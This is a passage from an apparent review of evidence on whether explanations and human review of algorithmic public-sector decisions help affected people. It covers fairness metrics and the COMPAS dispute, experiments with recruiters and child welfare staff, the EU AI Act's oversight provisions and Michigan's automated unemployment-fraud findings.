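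An agency can look for such influences without access to the model's inner workings, for example by removing the colleague's note from a sample of files, rerunning the model and seeing how often the recommendation changes. For a single case, the official has to check the draft's reasons against the file and the law. Reasons that pass this check can justify the authority's decision even if they did not produce the model's recommendation.

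## Do explanations and human review help the people affected?

People who receive specific reasons for a decision, or learn that an official took part in it, tend to rate it as fairer and trust the authority more. Most of this evidence comes from surveys about invented cases. Researchers have hardly studied whether explanations and human review help people get wrong decisions corrected.

Suppose a benefits office refuses a woman's claim because it has counted the same wage twice. Her reaction and the result can differ in four ways, which studies often merge:

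- She understands the decision if she can tell which income figure led to the refusal.
- She finds it fair if she thinks the office treated her properly.
- She trusts the office if she would rely on its judgement next time.
- She gets the decision corrected if the office removes the extra wage and pays her.

When an office wrongly denies an applicant money, a courteous but vague letter might make the decision seem fair and the office trustworthy without correcting the mistake. A clear letter might lower the applicant's trust by revealing the mistake, but it could also get them the money. Most studies measure perceived fairness and trust, which a questionnaire can record in a few minutes. To measure whether mistakes are corrected, researchers would have to follow real cases for months.

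### What the reviews cover

*State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023) is a scoping review of research on algorithmic transparency, conducted for the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes open government. A scoping review maps a field without judging the quality of the studies. The search covered work in English and Spanish from 2015 to 2022. The review included 41 documents, 25 from 10,391 database records and 16 from web searches and reference lists. Nineteen came from the United States or dealt with it, 16 concerned Europe and only three concerned Latin America.

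They concluded that little was known about what transparency achieves. They described four online experiments, but only two concerned decisions by public authorities. The others tested a contact-tracing app and the classification of film reviews. None of the four measured how many decisions were corrected.

Reviews from 2025 focus on public opinion. *Examining factors shaping citizens' perception of artificial intelligence in government* (2025) covers 41 articles from four databases and sorts the influences on people's views into six groups: perceived benefits, concerns, features of the service, trust, personal characteristics and external factors. Research on digital public services has a similar focus and consists mostly of surveys, many of them about chatbots, that ask whether people are satisfied with the service or intend to use it. Such findings help an authority that wants people to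 accept its system, but a claimant may have good reasons not to accept it.

### Access to the code or reasons for the decision

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, compared two kinds of transparency in experiments with a representative sample of 897 Dutch people. One was access, which lets independent experts inspect the algorithm, and the other was an explanation of its result. In one scenario, an authority refused a visa because the applicant had visited a "suspect country". In the other, an algorithm helped officials decide whether to search a house for evidence of welfare fraud.

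Explanations made the algorithm seem more trustworthy in both scenarios, while access did so only in the fraud scenario. Part of the effect carried over to trust in the official. *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the study in a different cultural setting. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Explanations again increased trust, but access also had an effect.

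Access to the code could protect claimants even if it had no effect on trust, because an expert who inspects the code may find a mistake that affects thousands of them. But access is hard to get. Valderrama and colleagues describe a study of 73 freedom of information requests in the United States that mentioned an algorithm or source code. Authorities supplied the algorithm or code in only 21 cases.

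General explanations of how a system works seem to have a limited effect on acceptance. *Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) surveyed representative samples in France, Germany and Italy about six systems, including some in public services. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people modestly more willing to delegate decisions to the systems, but concerns about privacy persisted.

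### Five versions of a refusal

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested which reasons make a public decision seem fair. Their 4,250 participants in Germany read about a refugee's request to move to another reception centre, a mother's application for bilingual daycare and a student's application for a master's programme. Each participant saw one of five kinds of reasoning, in decision letters that either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

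Participants rated fairness from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each kind of reasoning raised the average rating across the three cases, compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

| Reasoning | What the daycare letter said | Gain, human decision | Gain, automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Places are allocated under the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | Allocation depends on capacity, closeness to home and the starting date | 0.34 | 0.48 |
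| Rule and counterfactual | A wider search could have led to an offer | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Rule and cause | The chosen centres have no free places | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Specific reasons helped most, especially when a computer made the decision. People rated human decisions about 0.6 points fairer than automated ones when they got no reasons, but the gap shrank to about 0.2 points when they got a specific cause or a counterfactual.

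These ratings do not show whether the mother could use the reasons. The counterfactual suggests what she might do next time but does not help her find out whether this refusal was wrong. Even with the specific cause, she cannot check whether the centres gave a place to a child with a weaker claim.

### How people judge human intervention

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied a system Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 people who let their homes to holidaymakers, 20 of whom wanted the city to judge them by the rules they had broken.

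In the experiment that followed, 223 people recruited online read one of two versions of the procedure. In one, the AI system sent the owner a warning automatically. In the other, it flagged the property, and a civil servant evaluated the output and decided whether to send the warning. Participants rated the version with a civil servant about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. They also considered its decision-maker more able, better intentioned and more honest. Still, average ratings for good intentions were negative in both versions, at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without, on a scale from −3 to 3.

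Two earlier studies found no significant difference between automated decisions and decisions with human involvement. In those studies, a person supervised the system, checking either every decision or only the uncertain ones. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people value human involvement more when an official makes the decision than when one supervises the system. This is plausible, but their experiment did not include a supervising official, and they measured people's views differently from the earlier studies.

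Another experiment suggests that people care less about human responsiveness than about bias. Valderrama and colleagues report that Schiff and colleagues showed 1,460 American adults scenarios about child welfare and bail. Learning that an algorithm was biased lowered people's opinion of the government the most, while a lack of human responsiveness had the smallest effect.

None of this shows that human review protects anyone. Yurrita and colleagues told participants that the civil servant would evaluate the output, but participants could not check how well the civil servant did so. In practice, reviewers miss some wrong advice and reject some correct advice.

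### Do people understand more?

Researchers have studied understanding less than trust, and they often rely on self-reports. In *Better Together*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) took a more direct approach by giving 43 people tasks about an algorithm that Austria's employment service had planned to use to score job-seekers' prospects. Participants could consult 36 short explanations, written as questions and answers, about the system's data, workings, use and context.

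Participants who worked in groups built a shared understanding and found arguments for and against using the system, while those who worked alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks. Everyone had access to explanations, so the study cannot show how much the explanations helped. It also concerned a public debate about a whole system, which requires different information from an appeal against one decision.

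People can feel that they understand an algorithm when they don't. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, 2024) reports experiments in which merely believing that an explanation was available made people feel they understood the algorithm better, even if they never read it. This could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A link labelled "How we made this decision" might therefore reassure claimants who never click on it. Asking claimants which fact led to the refusal and what evidence could change it would test their understanding better than asking whether they feel they understand.

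### From an explanation to an appeal

People need solid arguments to contest a decision, and Yurrita and colleagues (2023) point out that they need explanations to form those arguments. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) examined this link in *Two Means to an End Goal* by interviewing 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI. The experts discussed a fictional claimant flagged by the French family benefits agency's fraud algorithm. The researchers did not ask real claimants what they needed.

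Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues draw on the interviews to distinguish descriptive explanations, which show how a system works, from normative ones, which justify its use or its decisions. A claimant might learn that a change of address raised her score, but not why the authority is allowed to count it against her. She could challenge an incorrect address on her own, but challenging the use of addresses in general might take a joint campaign or a class action. She might also go to an ombudsperson instead of a court. Experts warned that explanations would achieve little if such channels were hard to find, or if the system deliberately targeted vulnerable people. One expected authorities that did this properly to be "submerged" by requests.

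To appeal an individual decision, a claimant needs to know which facts the authority used, which rule it applied, the deadline for a challenge and who can change the result. A list of feature weights may contain none of this. For example, a claimant who was told "Income added 0.40 to your score, household size 0.15 and a recent change in income 0.10" would not learn which income figure the office used or whether any legal limit applied.

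Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, describe a real case from CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. The agency told a person living alone that their income exceeded the limit for a household of one. The record of the appeal gives the figures and the rule. With these, the agency could have written:

> We have stopped your CalFresh benefits. We counted $728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment insurance, which makes $2,678.41. The limit for a household of one is $2,082. Under section 63-409.111 of the state's Manual of Policies and Procedures, a household above the limit is not eligible. A computer program calculated your income from [records used]. [Name] checked the result and made the decision. If you think any of this is wrong, you can ask for a hearing by [date]. The hearing officer took no part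 in this decision and can reverse it. You can ask for a hearing or see your records by contacting [address and telephone number].

The wording, the hearing arrangements and the account of the computer's role are illustrative, and nobody has tested this notice on claimants. But a claimant whose unemployment insurance had already ended could see the mistake at once. A claimant who found a $50 error could also see that correcting it would not change the result, because the income was $596.41 over the limit.

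A notice is harder to write when no fixed limit decides the case. If a fraud model flags a claim and an official then refuses it, the notice should identify the missing or inconsistent evidence behind the refusal and mention the flag, in line with Article 86 of the AI Act.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also built a tool that checks whether the reasons in a notice support the outcome under the law. They tested it on 50 appeal cases, each in its original form and with the outcome reversed, and it classified about 98% of these versions correctly. They say the tool reveals legal violations in explanations that look reasonable to readers. But they created the inconsistent examples by reversing the outcome, so the test does not show how many real notices are faulty. The tool also does not check the recorded facts, so it would not detect that an office had counted a wage twice.

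### Can explanations raise trust in a bad decision?

Explanations that make people trust a wrong decision may discourage them from challenging it. Henning and Langenbach's results give some grounds for this worry. The sentence about applicable regulations contained no information about the case, but it still made decisions seem fairer. For human decisions, it raised perceived fairness nearly half as much as stating a specific cause did, and for automated decisions about a quarter as much.

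Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, similarly found that explaining a police system's recommendations increased citizens' trust, whatever form the explanation took. One of the two experiments, with 1,005 participants, also added instructions on how to get the desired result. These had a limited further effect, according to an earlier abstract, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021). Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, regardless of the explanation's content.

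There is also evidence that people pay attention to the content of explanations. Henning and Langenbach's participants rated specific reasons much higher than empty ones, and the Americans who learned that an algorithm was biased thought less of the government. An explanation that reveals a problem can therefore reduce trust, which is appropriate.

These experiments do not show how serious the danger is, because they did not compare reactions to correct and incorrect decisions. A suitable experiment would give some participants a correct refusal and others a refusal containing a factual mistake, with either empty or specific reasons in each case. Good reasons should make people more likely to challenge the mistaken refusal, but not much more likely to challenge the correct one.

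### Appeals and corrected decisions

There are hardly any data on whether explanations lead to more appeals or corrected decisions. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a survey experiment on employment and unemployment decisions that looked at whether people would use legal channels against algorithms, but many people who say they would appeal may never do so. The Child Poverty Action Group found faults in Universal Credit decisions, but its findings do not show how many claimants lost money because of those faults.

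Appeal rates alone would not be enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that an office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and that every wrongly refused claimant who appeals wins:

| | Old letter | Clear letter | Reassuring letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 40% | 80% | 40% |

Both new letters reduce the number of appeals, but only the clear one helps claimants. After reading it, some people without a case decide not to appeal, and others realise that they have a case. The reassuring letter discourages people with and without a case equally, so the success rate of appeals stays at 40% while uncorrected wrong refusals rise from 80 to 88.

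An authority could find out which effect its own letters have by sending different versions to randomly chosen claimants and having experts recheck a sample of all refusals. Appeal records cannot replace that sample because they leave out everyone who never appealed. This is true even of detailed records such as California's published hearing decisions, which include the agency's reasons, the claimant's objections and the outcome.

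## Does human review reduce discrimination?

Human reviewers can reduce discrimination by an AI system, but they can also fail to correct it or add their own. In a large European experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. Child welfare workers in Pennsylvania, by contrast, made decisions with a smaller racial gap than their tool's scores alone would have produced.

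### How bias enters a decision

Predictive models learn from records that may cover some groups more closely than others. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, interviewed staff in Allegheny County who thought that people reported Black families too readily. One caseworker was handling a report about a white boy who needed nine root canals. His dentist had known for years that he was missing appointments but had not reported it, and the caseworker thought this was because the boy was white. Staff also pointed out that the county's data includes families who use public services but not those who pay for private therapy.

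The target a model is trained to predict can be skewed too. Designers often choose something they can count, such as arrests, because they cannot observe what they care about, such as crime. If police patrol one district more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour. Similarly, health systems that use past spending to measure need underestimate the needs of people who received too little care. Deleting race from the data does not solve this, because the model still learns to predict the skewed target.

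Even with good records and a sensible target, a model may make more mistakes about one group than another, for example because its training data include few cases from that group. The reviewer is a further source of bias. Someone who follows advice selectively, as some citizens did in the Dutch teacher experiments, can discriminate even when the model is fair.

### Why equal precision can mean unequal errors

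Suppose a fraud model assesses 1,000 claims from each of two groups. Four measures describe the result:

- The **base rate** (p) is the share of a group's claims that are fraudulent.
- The **true positive rate** (TPR) is the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags.
- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of honest claims that the model flags.
- **Precision**, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flags that are right.

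| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims (base rate) | 300 (30%) | 500 (50%) |
| Fraudulent claims flagged (TPR) | 180 (60%) | 300 (60%) |
| All flags | 300 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are right (PPV) | 60% | 60% |
| Honest claims flagged (FPR) | 120 of 700 (17%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |

Flagged claimants are equally likely to have committed fraud in both groups, and the model catches the same share of fraud in each. But an honest claimant in group B is more than twice as likely to be investigated. If a flag delays payment by ten days, honest claimants wait an average of 1.7 extra days in group A and 4 in group B.

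Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this follows from arithmetic:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

To see why, start with the right flags, which make up a share TPR × p of all claims. At a precision of 60%, there are two wrong flags for every three right ones, which is the factor (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing the wrong flags by the honest share of claims, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

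- Group A: 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.17
- Group B: 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40

If base rates differ, a model that makes mistakes cannot have the same precision, true positive rate and false positive rate in both groups. The agency could lower group B's false positive rate to 17% and still catch 60% of its fraud, but then 78% of the flags in group B would be correct, compared with 60% in group A, so a flagged claimant in group A would be more likely to be innocent.

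### The dispute over COMPAS

This conflict became famous in 2016 through COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* classifies defendants as higher risk if they scored 5 or more out of 10, and as reoffenders if they were arrested again within two years.

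| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Not arrested again, but rated higher risk (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Arrested again, but rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Rated higher risk and arrested again (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, its maker, answered that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both sets of figures were correct. Chouldechova explains that a tool with equal precision must have unequal error rates when the base rates differ. If COMPAS had had the same precision (61%) and the same true positive rate (63%) for both groups, its false positive rate would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for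 white defendants. By this calculation, the different base rates explain about 16 of the 21 percentage points between the groups' actual false positive rates.

Which measure to use depends partly on whose position one takes. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how often such scores are right. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica argued that things look very different to defendants whom the tool has wrongly classed as future criminals. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) similarly suggests that precision matters more to the decision-maker and error rates more to the people judged.

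The arithmetic assumes that the recorded base rates are correct, but they may not be. An arrest is a proxy for a crime, so part of the difference between 51% and 39% could reflect differences in policing. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also corrects a processing error in ProPublica's data, which lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes the precision figures too, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

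### What should a reviewer equalise?

Reviewers told to "ensure fairness" could handle the claims in groups A and B in different ways. One might treat a flag as equally serious in both groups, because it is equally likely to be right. Another might be more lenient with group B to protect its honest claimants. A third might aim to investigate the same share of each group, a standard called statistical parity. Each could call the other two unfair, so the agency has to decide which measure of fairness to use before asking reviewers to apply it.

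Leniency lets more fraud go undetected if reviewers cannot tell which flags are wrong. They would have to clear 286 of the 500 flags at random to lower group B's false positive rate to 17%. The agency would then catch only 26% of the fraud in group B, compared with 60% in group A.

Reviewers with better evidence can do much more. If they remove five in six false flags in each group and no correct ones, the false positive rates fall to 3% and 7%. Precision rises to 90% in both groups, and the true positive rates stay at 60%. The measures still conflict, but far fewer people are wrongly flagged. How much human review can improve fairness therefore depends heavily on whether reviewers have relevant information that the model lacks.

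Reviewers also cannot tell the false positive rate from a single file. Someone has to calculate it across many cases, including some that the system did not flag, and tell the reviewers if it is higher for one group.

*Fairness in Publicly Funded Services* (2026), an international review by Israel's Myers-JDC-Brookdale Institute, gives similar advice. It draws on academic articles, official reports, media coverage and interviews with three Israeli AI experts. It recommends that public bodies first examine what a system is for and then decide at the outset what fairness means for it, because early design decisions limit what later safeguards can achieve. It also calls for controlled pilots and warns that no single solution suits every system. The advice is sensible and fits the arithmetic, but the review maps risks and remedies and does not measure whether agencies that follow the advice discriminate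 less.

### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre directly tested whether people correct a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a sum to pay back to a lender. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do.

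They then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in the same two countries. Each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had really performed. The researchers assigned them to one of three conditions:

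- 460 decided without AI.
- 474 received advice from a "fair" system, which did not use gender or nationality.
- 477 received advice from a "generic" system, which used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

Participants followed the advice in about 55% of cases whether or not the system was biased, as Gaudeul and colleagues also report in a conference abstract. Choosing at random would have produced 50%. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the advice of either system.

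Even this weak influence affected who was chosen. Without AI, participants favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair system removed the bias against men but did not reduce the bias against Italians. With the generic system, participants discriminated against women and Italians. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it.

The researchers told participants that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic, including gender, affected an applicant's grade. The result therefore casts doubt on the idea that reviewers will correct discrimination once an explanation reveals it.

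They had a reason to go along with it, because they earned more if they picked the applicant who performed better, and the generic model was more accurate on the data used to build it. Real employers can create the same incentive. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

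The "fair" label needs some caution. The researchers first tried software that corrects bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at once, so they left both out of the model. The model still used income, which can carry information about gender.

These results don't show how public officials would behave. Officials usually have to give reasons and apply rules on equal treatment, and they don't earn more by picking a better performer. They can often consult a file or ask for documents, whereas the participants knew only a few characteristics of each applicant. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear rules on overrides and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, but the experiment did not test either measure.

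### Child welfare workers and a tool's racial gap

The strongest evidence that reviewers can help comes from the county in Pennsylvania that uses a tool to score reports of child abuse and neglect. Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made using the tool with what would have happened if the county had simply investigated every child who scored 15 or more out of 20. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points under the tool alone, but staff reduced it to 9.

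The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). The table gives the corrected figures for reports where staff had a choice.

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
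| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Staff thus kept most of the tool's disparity out of their decisions. But the disparity in those decisions was only slightly smaller than before the county started using the tool, so the reported reduction is relative to a policy the county never adopted.

The size of the result also depends on that hypothetical policy. Cheng and colleagues chose a cut-off of 15 partly because the policy would then have led to about as many investigations as the staff's decisions did. The rates no longer match in the corrected data, where the policy would have led to investigations of about 59% of the Black and white children, while staff investigated about 47%. A stricter cut-off gives a smaller gap. Scores were high enough to make investigation the default for 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children,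 a gap of 11.7 points, which is still wider than the gap in the staff's decisions. In the original data, the staff's decisions had the smaller gap at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

A smaller gap in investigation rates, the measure used in this comparison (statistical parity), is not necessarily fairer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a higher rate could be justified if children in one group were at greater risk. They also checked decisions against later events, such as a child's removal from home. The difference in accuracy between Black and white children was 13.6 points for the tool alone and 5.8 points for staff with the tool. However, an investigation can itself lead to a removal, and nobody knows what would have happened to a child if staff had decided differently. The comparison of overall accuracy also depended on the data. The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff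 with the tool in the original analysis, but 2 points less accurate in the corrected one.

### How staff narrowed the gap

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors. The staff looked at the whole report and discounted the score when they thought it relied too heavily on a family's past contact with public services. In one case, a family that had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times received the maximum score of 20. The caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would have achieved nothing. Staff often discussed difficult cases together, which may also have limited individual biases.

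According to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), an article about the study for general readers, most workers called the smaller gap an unintended side effect of considering each case in context. But five caseworkers said they considered a family's race to adjust for biased reporting. That could correct an injustice, but it leaves each caseworker to decide how much to correct.

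The interviews make it plausible that extra knowledge explains the result, but they do not prove it. They took place in July 2021, three years after the period the figures cover, by which time the county was using a newer version of the tool. Discretion also does not always narrow racial gaps. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of bail hearings in which judges widened them by departing from a risk tool.

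### Adding people to a tool, or a tool to people

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical" because the designers never meant the tool to work without people. They compared decisions in Allegheny County before and after the county introduced the tool, using data from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, mainly among high-risk reports.

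That is a larger change than the 0.7 points between the first and last rows of the table above, perhaps because the two analyses cover different years and Rittenhouse and colleagues count reports rather than children. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped to develop the tool, so independent confirmation would be useful. The findings are still compatible, because staff may have corrected some of the tool's bias while the tool reduced some of theirs.

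A randomised trial in another American county found an effect in the same direction. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, gave teams of social workers access to a similar risk score for a random selection of families, covering 4,681 children in all. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median risk score than a non-Black child with a similar score. Teams that could see the score investigated both at similar rates. But only 170 of the children were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

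The trial shows what happened when officials who already decided these cases received a tool. Oversight laws depend on a different comparison, between a tool with a reviewer and the same tool without one. Grimon and Mills could not let the algorithm decide alone for a group of families, for legal and practical reasons, so they estimated what would have happened. They found that workers with the tool probably treated Hispanic and low-income children more equally than the tool would have alone.

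### Can Article 14 deliver fairness?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which include equal treatment. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness*, conclude that the Act expects overseers to counter bias, but note that its binding articles never define fairness.

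They give two further reasons for having a person involved. A person or organisation can be liable for an unfair decision, which a machine cannot. A person can also respond to circumstances that a model does not include, as the Pennsylvania caseworker did on seeing that an investigation would be pointless. But liability could be unfair to the reviewer. Corrêa and colleagues describe the individual overseer as the "last and weakest link" in a chain where other people choose the model, the screen and the working conditions.

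Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for leaving most decisions about oversight measures to providers, who may know little about the people a particular agency serves. Providers must monitor their systems after sale, so they can learn from deployers later, but the Act does not require the two to design oversight together beforehand. Corrêa and colleagues argue that they should, and that agencies should teach reviewers about the groups and places a system affects. Such knowledge might help a reviewer spot a misleading record, but the recruiters and bankers knew their system used gender and followed its advice anyway.

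Other legal writers argue for measuring results. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that without continuous and rigorous assessment, human oversight may fail to protect people and could even make things worse for them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines effective oversight by its "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" and includes "promoting fairness" among those outcomes (EDPS, 2025). An agency applying this definition would compare error rates between groups, both for the system's advice and for the decisions after review. The recent amendment on sensitive data could help it do so.

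## What happened in welfare, child protection and fraud detection?

In Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, human review did not stop public agencies from wrongly accusing people of fraud or demanding money they did not owe. No one reviewed some decisions, and in others staff applied the same faulty rule as the computer. Child protection staff in Pennsylvania did better, as they were less likely to follow risk scores that a technical fault had distorted.

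### How much discretion officials kept

Putri and Syahrina classified 21 studies by how automation changed officials' discretion. Thirteen of the studies were on social welfare and public health, by far the most studied area.

| Area | Studies | Effect on officials' discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Employment services | 4 | Strongly narrowed |
| Social welfare and public health | 13 | Narrowed, except in unusual cases |
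| Permits, licences and similar administration | 2 | Supported, partly narrowed |
| Courts | 1 | Supported, partly narrowed |
| Policing and security | 1 | Largely intact |

They argue that the effect depends on how standardised decisions were before automation. Employment services already sorted jobseekers into categories, so software could take over much of the work. At Estonia's unemployment insurance fund, the law leaves nothing to interpret in individual cases, and only the people who write the rules have discretion. Security officials, who deal with uncertain, changing situations, kept most of their discretion.

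In welfare, officials still handle appeals, incomplete data and conflicting records, but they no longer assess every case from the beginning. In the Swedish municipality of Trelleborg, which automated part of its social assistance, practitioners estimated that the software made about a third of the decision.

Officials can also influence a system's output without formally overriding it. In one American child welfare agency, 80% of practitioners said an algorithm for assessing children's needs contradicted their expertise. Some caseworkers changed the scores they entered so that foster carers would receive more money. An auditor who counted overrides would miss this, because the system's output and the final decision would match.

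The link with standardisation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Portuguese employment staff did work as standardised as their Polish colleagues' but kept much of their discretion, apparently because their system worked poorly. How well a system works may therefore matter as much as the kind of decision. The review's search was narrow, and ten of the 21 studies come from Sweden or the Netherlands. The review also lists one article, on Dutch national security, under both welfare and policing, so it compares only 20 different articles.

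Less discretion does not necessarily mean worse decisions. A fixed rule can protect claimants from a prejudiced caseworker if the rule is right. The studies mostly cover who makes the decisions, with much less on how often those decisions are correct.

### Two literatures on fraud detection

*Conditions of benefits and risks when algorithmic technology is implemented* (2026), a University of Twente review of 157 studies on policing and fraud detection, finds that engineering papers concentrate on potential benefits and social science papers on risks. Both could be right about the same system, because an engineer might measure how accurately a model picks out known frauds in old records, while a social scientist might interview people whom an agency wrongly accused.

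The review links benefits to systems that fit an agency's legal and policy objectives, and risks to systems designed with a "model of threat", which presumably means treating the public as potential offenders. It also argues that outcomes depend on technical quality, how staff work with the system and the institution around them, which all affect one another. These conditions come from a reading of the literature, not from a comparison of agencies that did and did not meet them. It is still useful to ask whether a failed system met them, and the answers for Michigan and Australia are fairly clear.

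### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that a state document described MiDAS as designed to work "without human intervention". The system used fixed rules, and the judge in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan) called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

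The judge's opinion describes how it worked:

1. The program compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had declared.
2. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.
3. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also wrote that any mistake was unintentional.
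4. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded repayment with a penalty and interest. It could then start the seizure of tax refunds and wages.

Fraud differs from a mistake because the person means to deceive, but nothing in the program could assess what a claimant had meant.

Staff could carry out every stage except producing the questionnaire, but they used the same decision rules as the program to decide whether a claimant had committed fraud. Human involvement did not help Patti Jo Cahoo. An examiner opened a fraud case against her in May 2014, almost a year after she had stopped receiving benefits. The questionnaire went to an online account that she no longer read. Because she did not reply, the agency found a year later that she had committed fraud, and demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

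The records also make it hard to tell what staff did. In the case of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, an employee opened the files, but the word "batch", which marked automatic steps, appeared next to the decisions. The decision stages followed each other within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness still believed that an examiner had made the decisions. An agency that wants to prove human involvement therefore needs to record what the person examined as well as their name.

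### Did Michigan's investigators make a difference?

In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished rechecking the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for cases the computer decided and cases it passed to an investigator.

| | Computer alone | Computer, then investigator |
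|---|---|---|
| Cases rechecked | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Fraud findings reversed | 85% | 44% |

The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random and may have sent them the ones with stronger evidence, so these figures don't show that investigators prevented about half of the errors. A 44% reversal rate is still very high for findings that can cost people several times the original sum.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on the cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributes 72% of these reversals to one practice. The agency had spread a claimant's wages evenly over a whole quarter and concluded that the person had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The federal Department of Labor later disallowed this. An investigator who followed the practice carefully would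 still have reached the wrong answer.

A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. In most cases, people had received too much but had not intended to commit fraud. The often-quoted error rate of 93% dates from when the state had rechecked only 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017). The final rate for cases that the computer decided alone was 85%.

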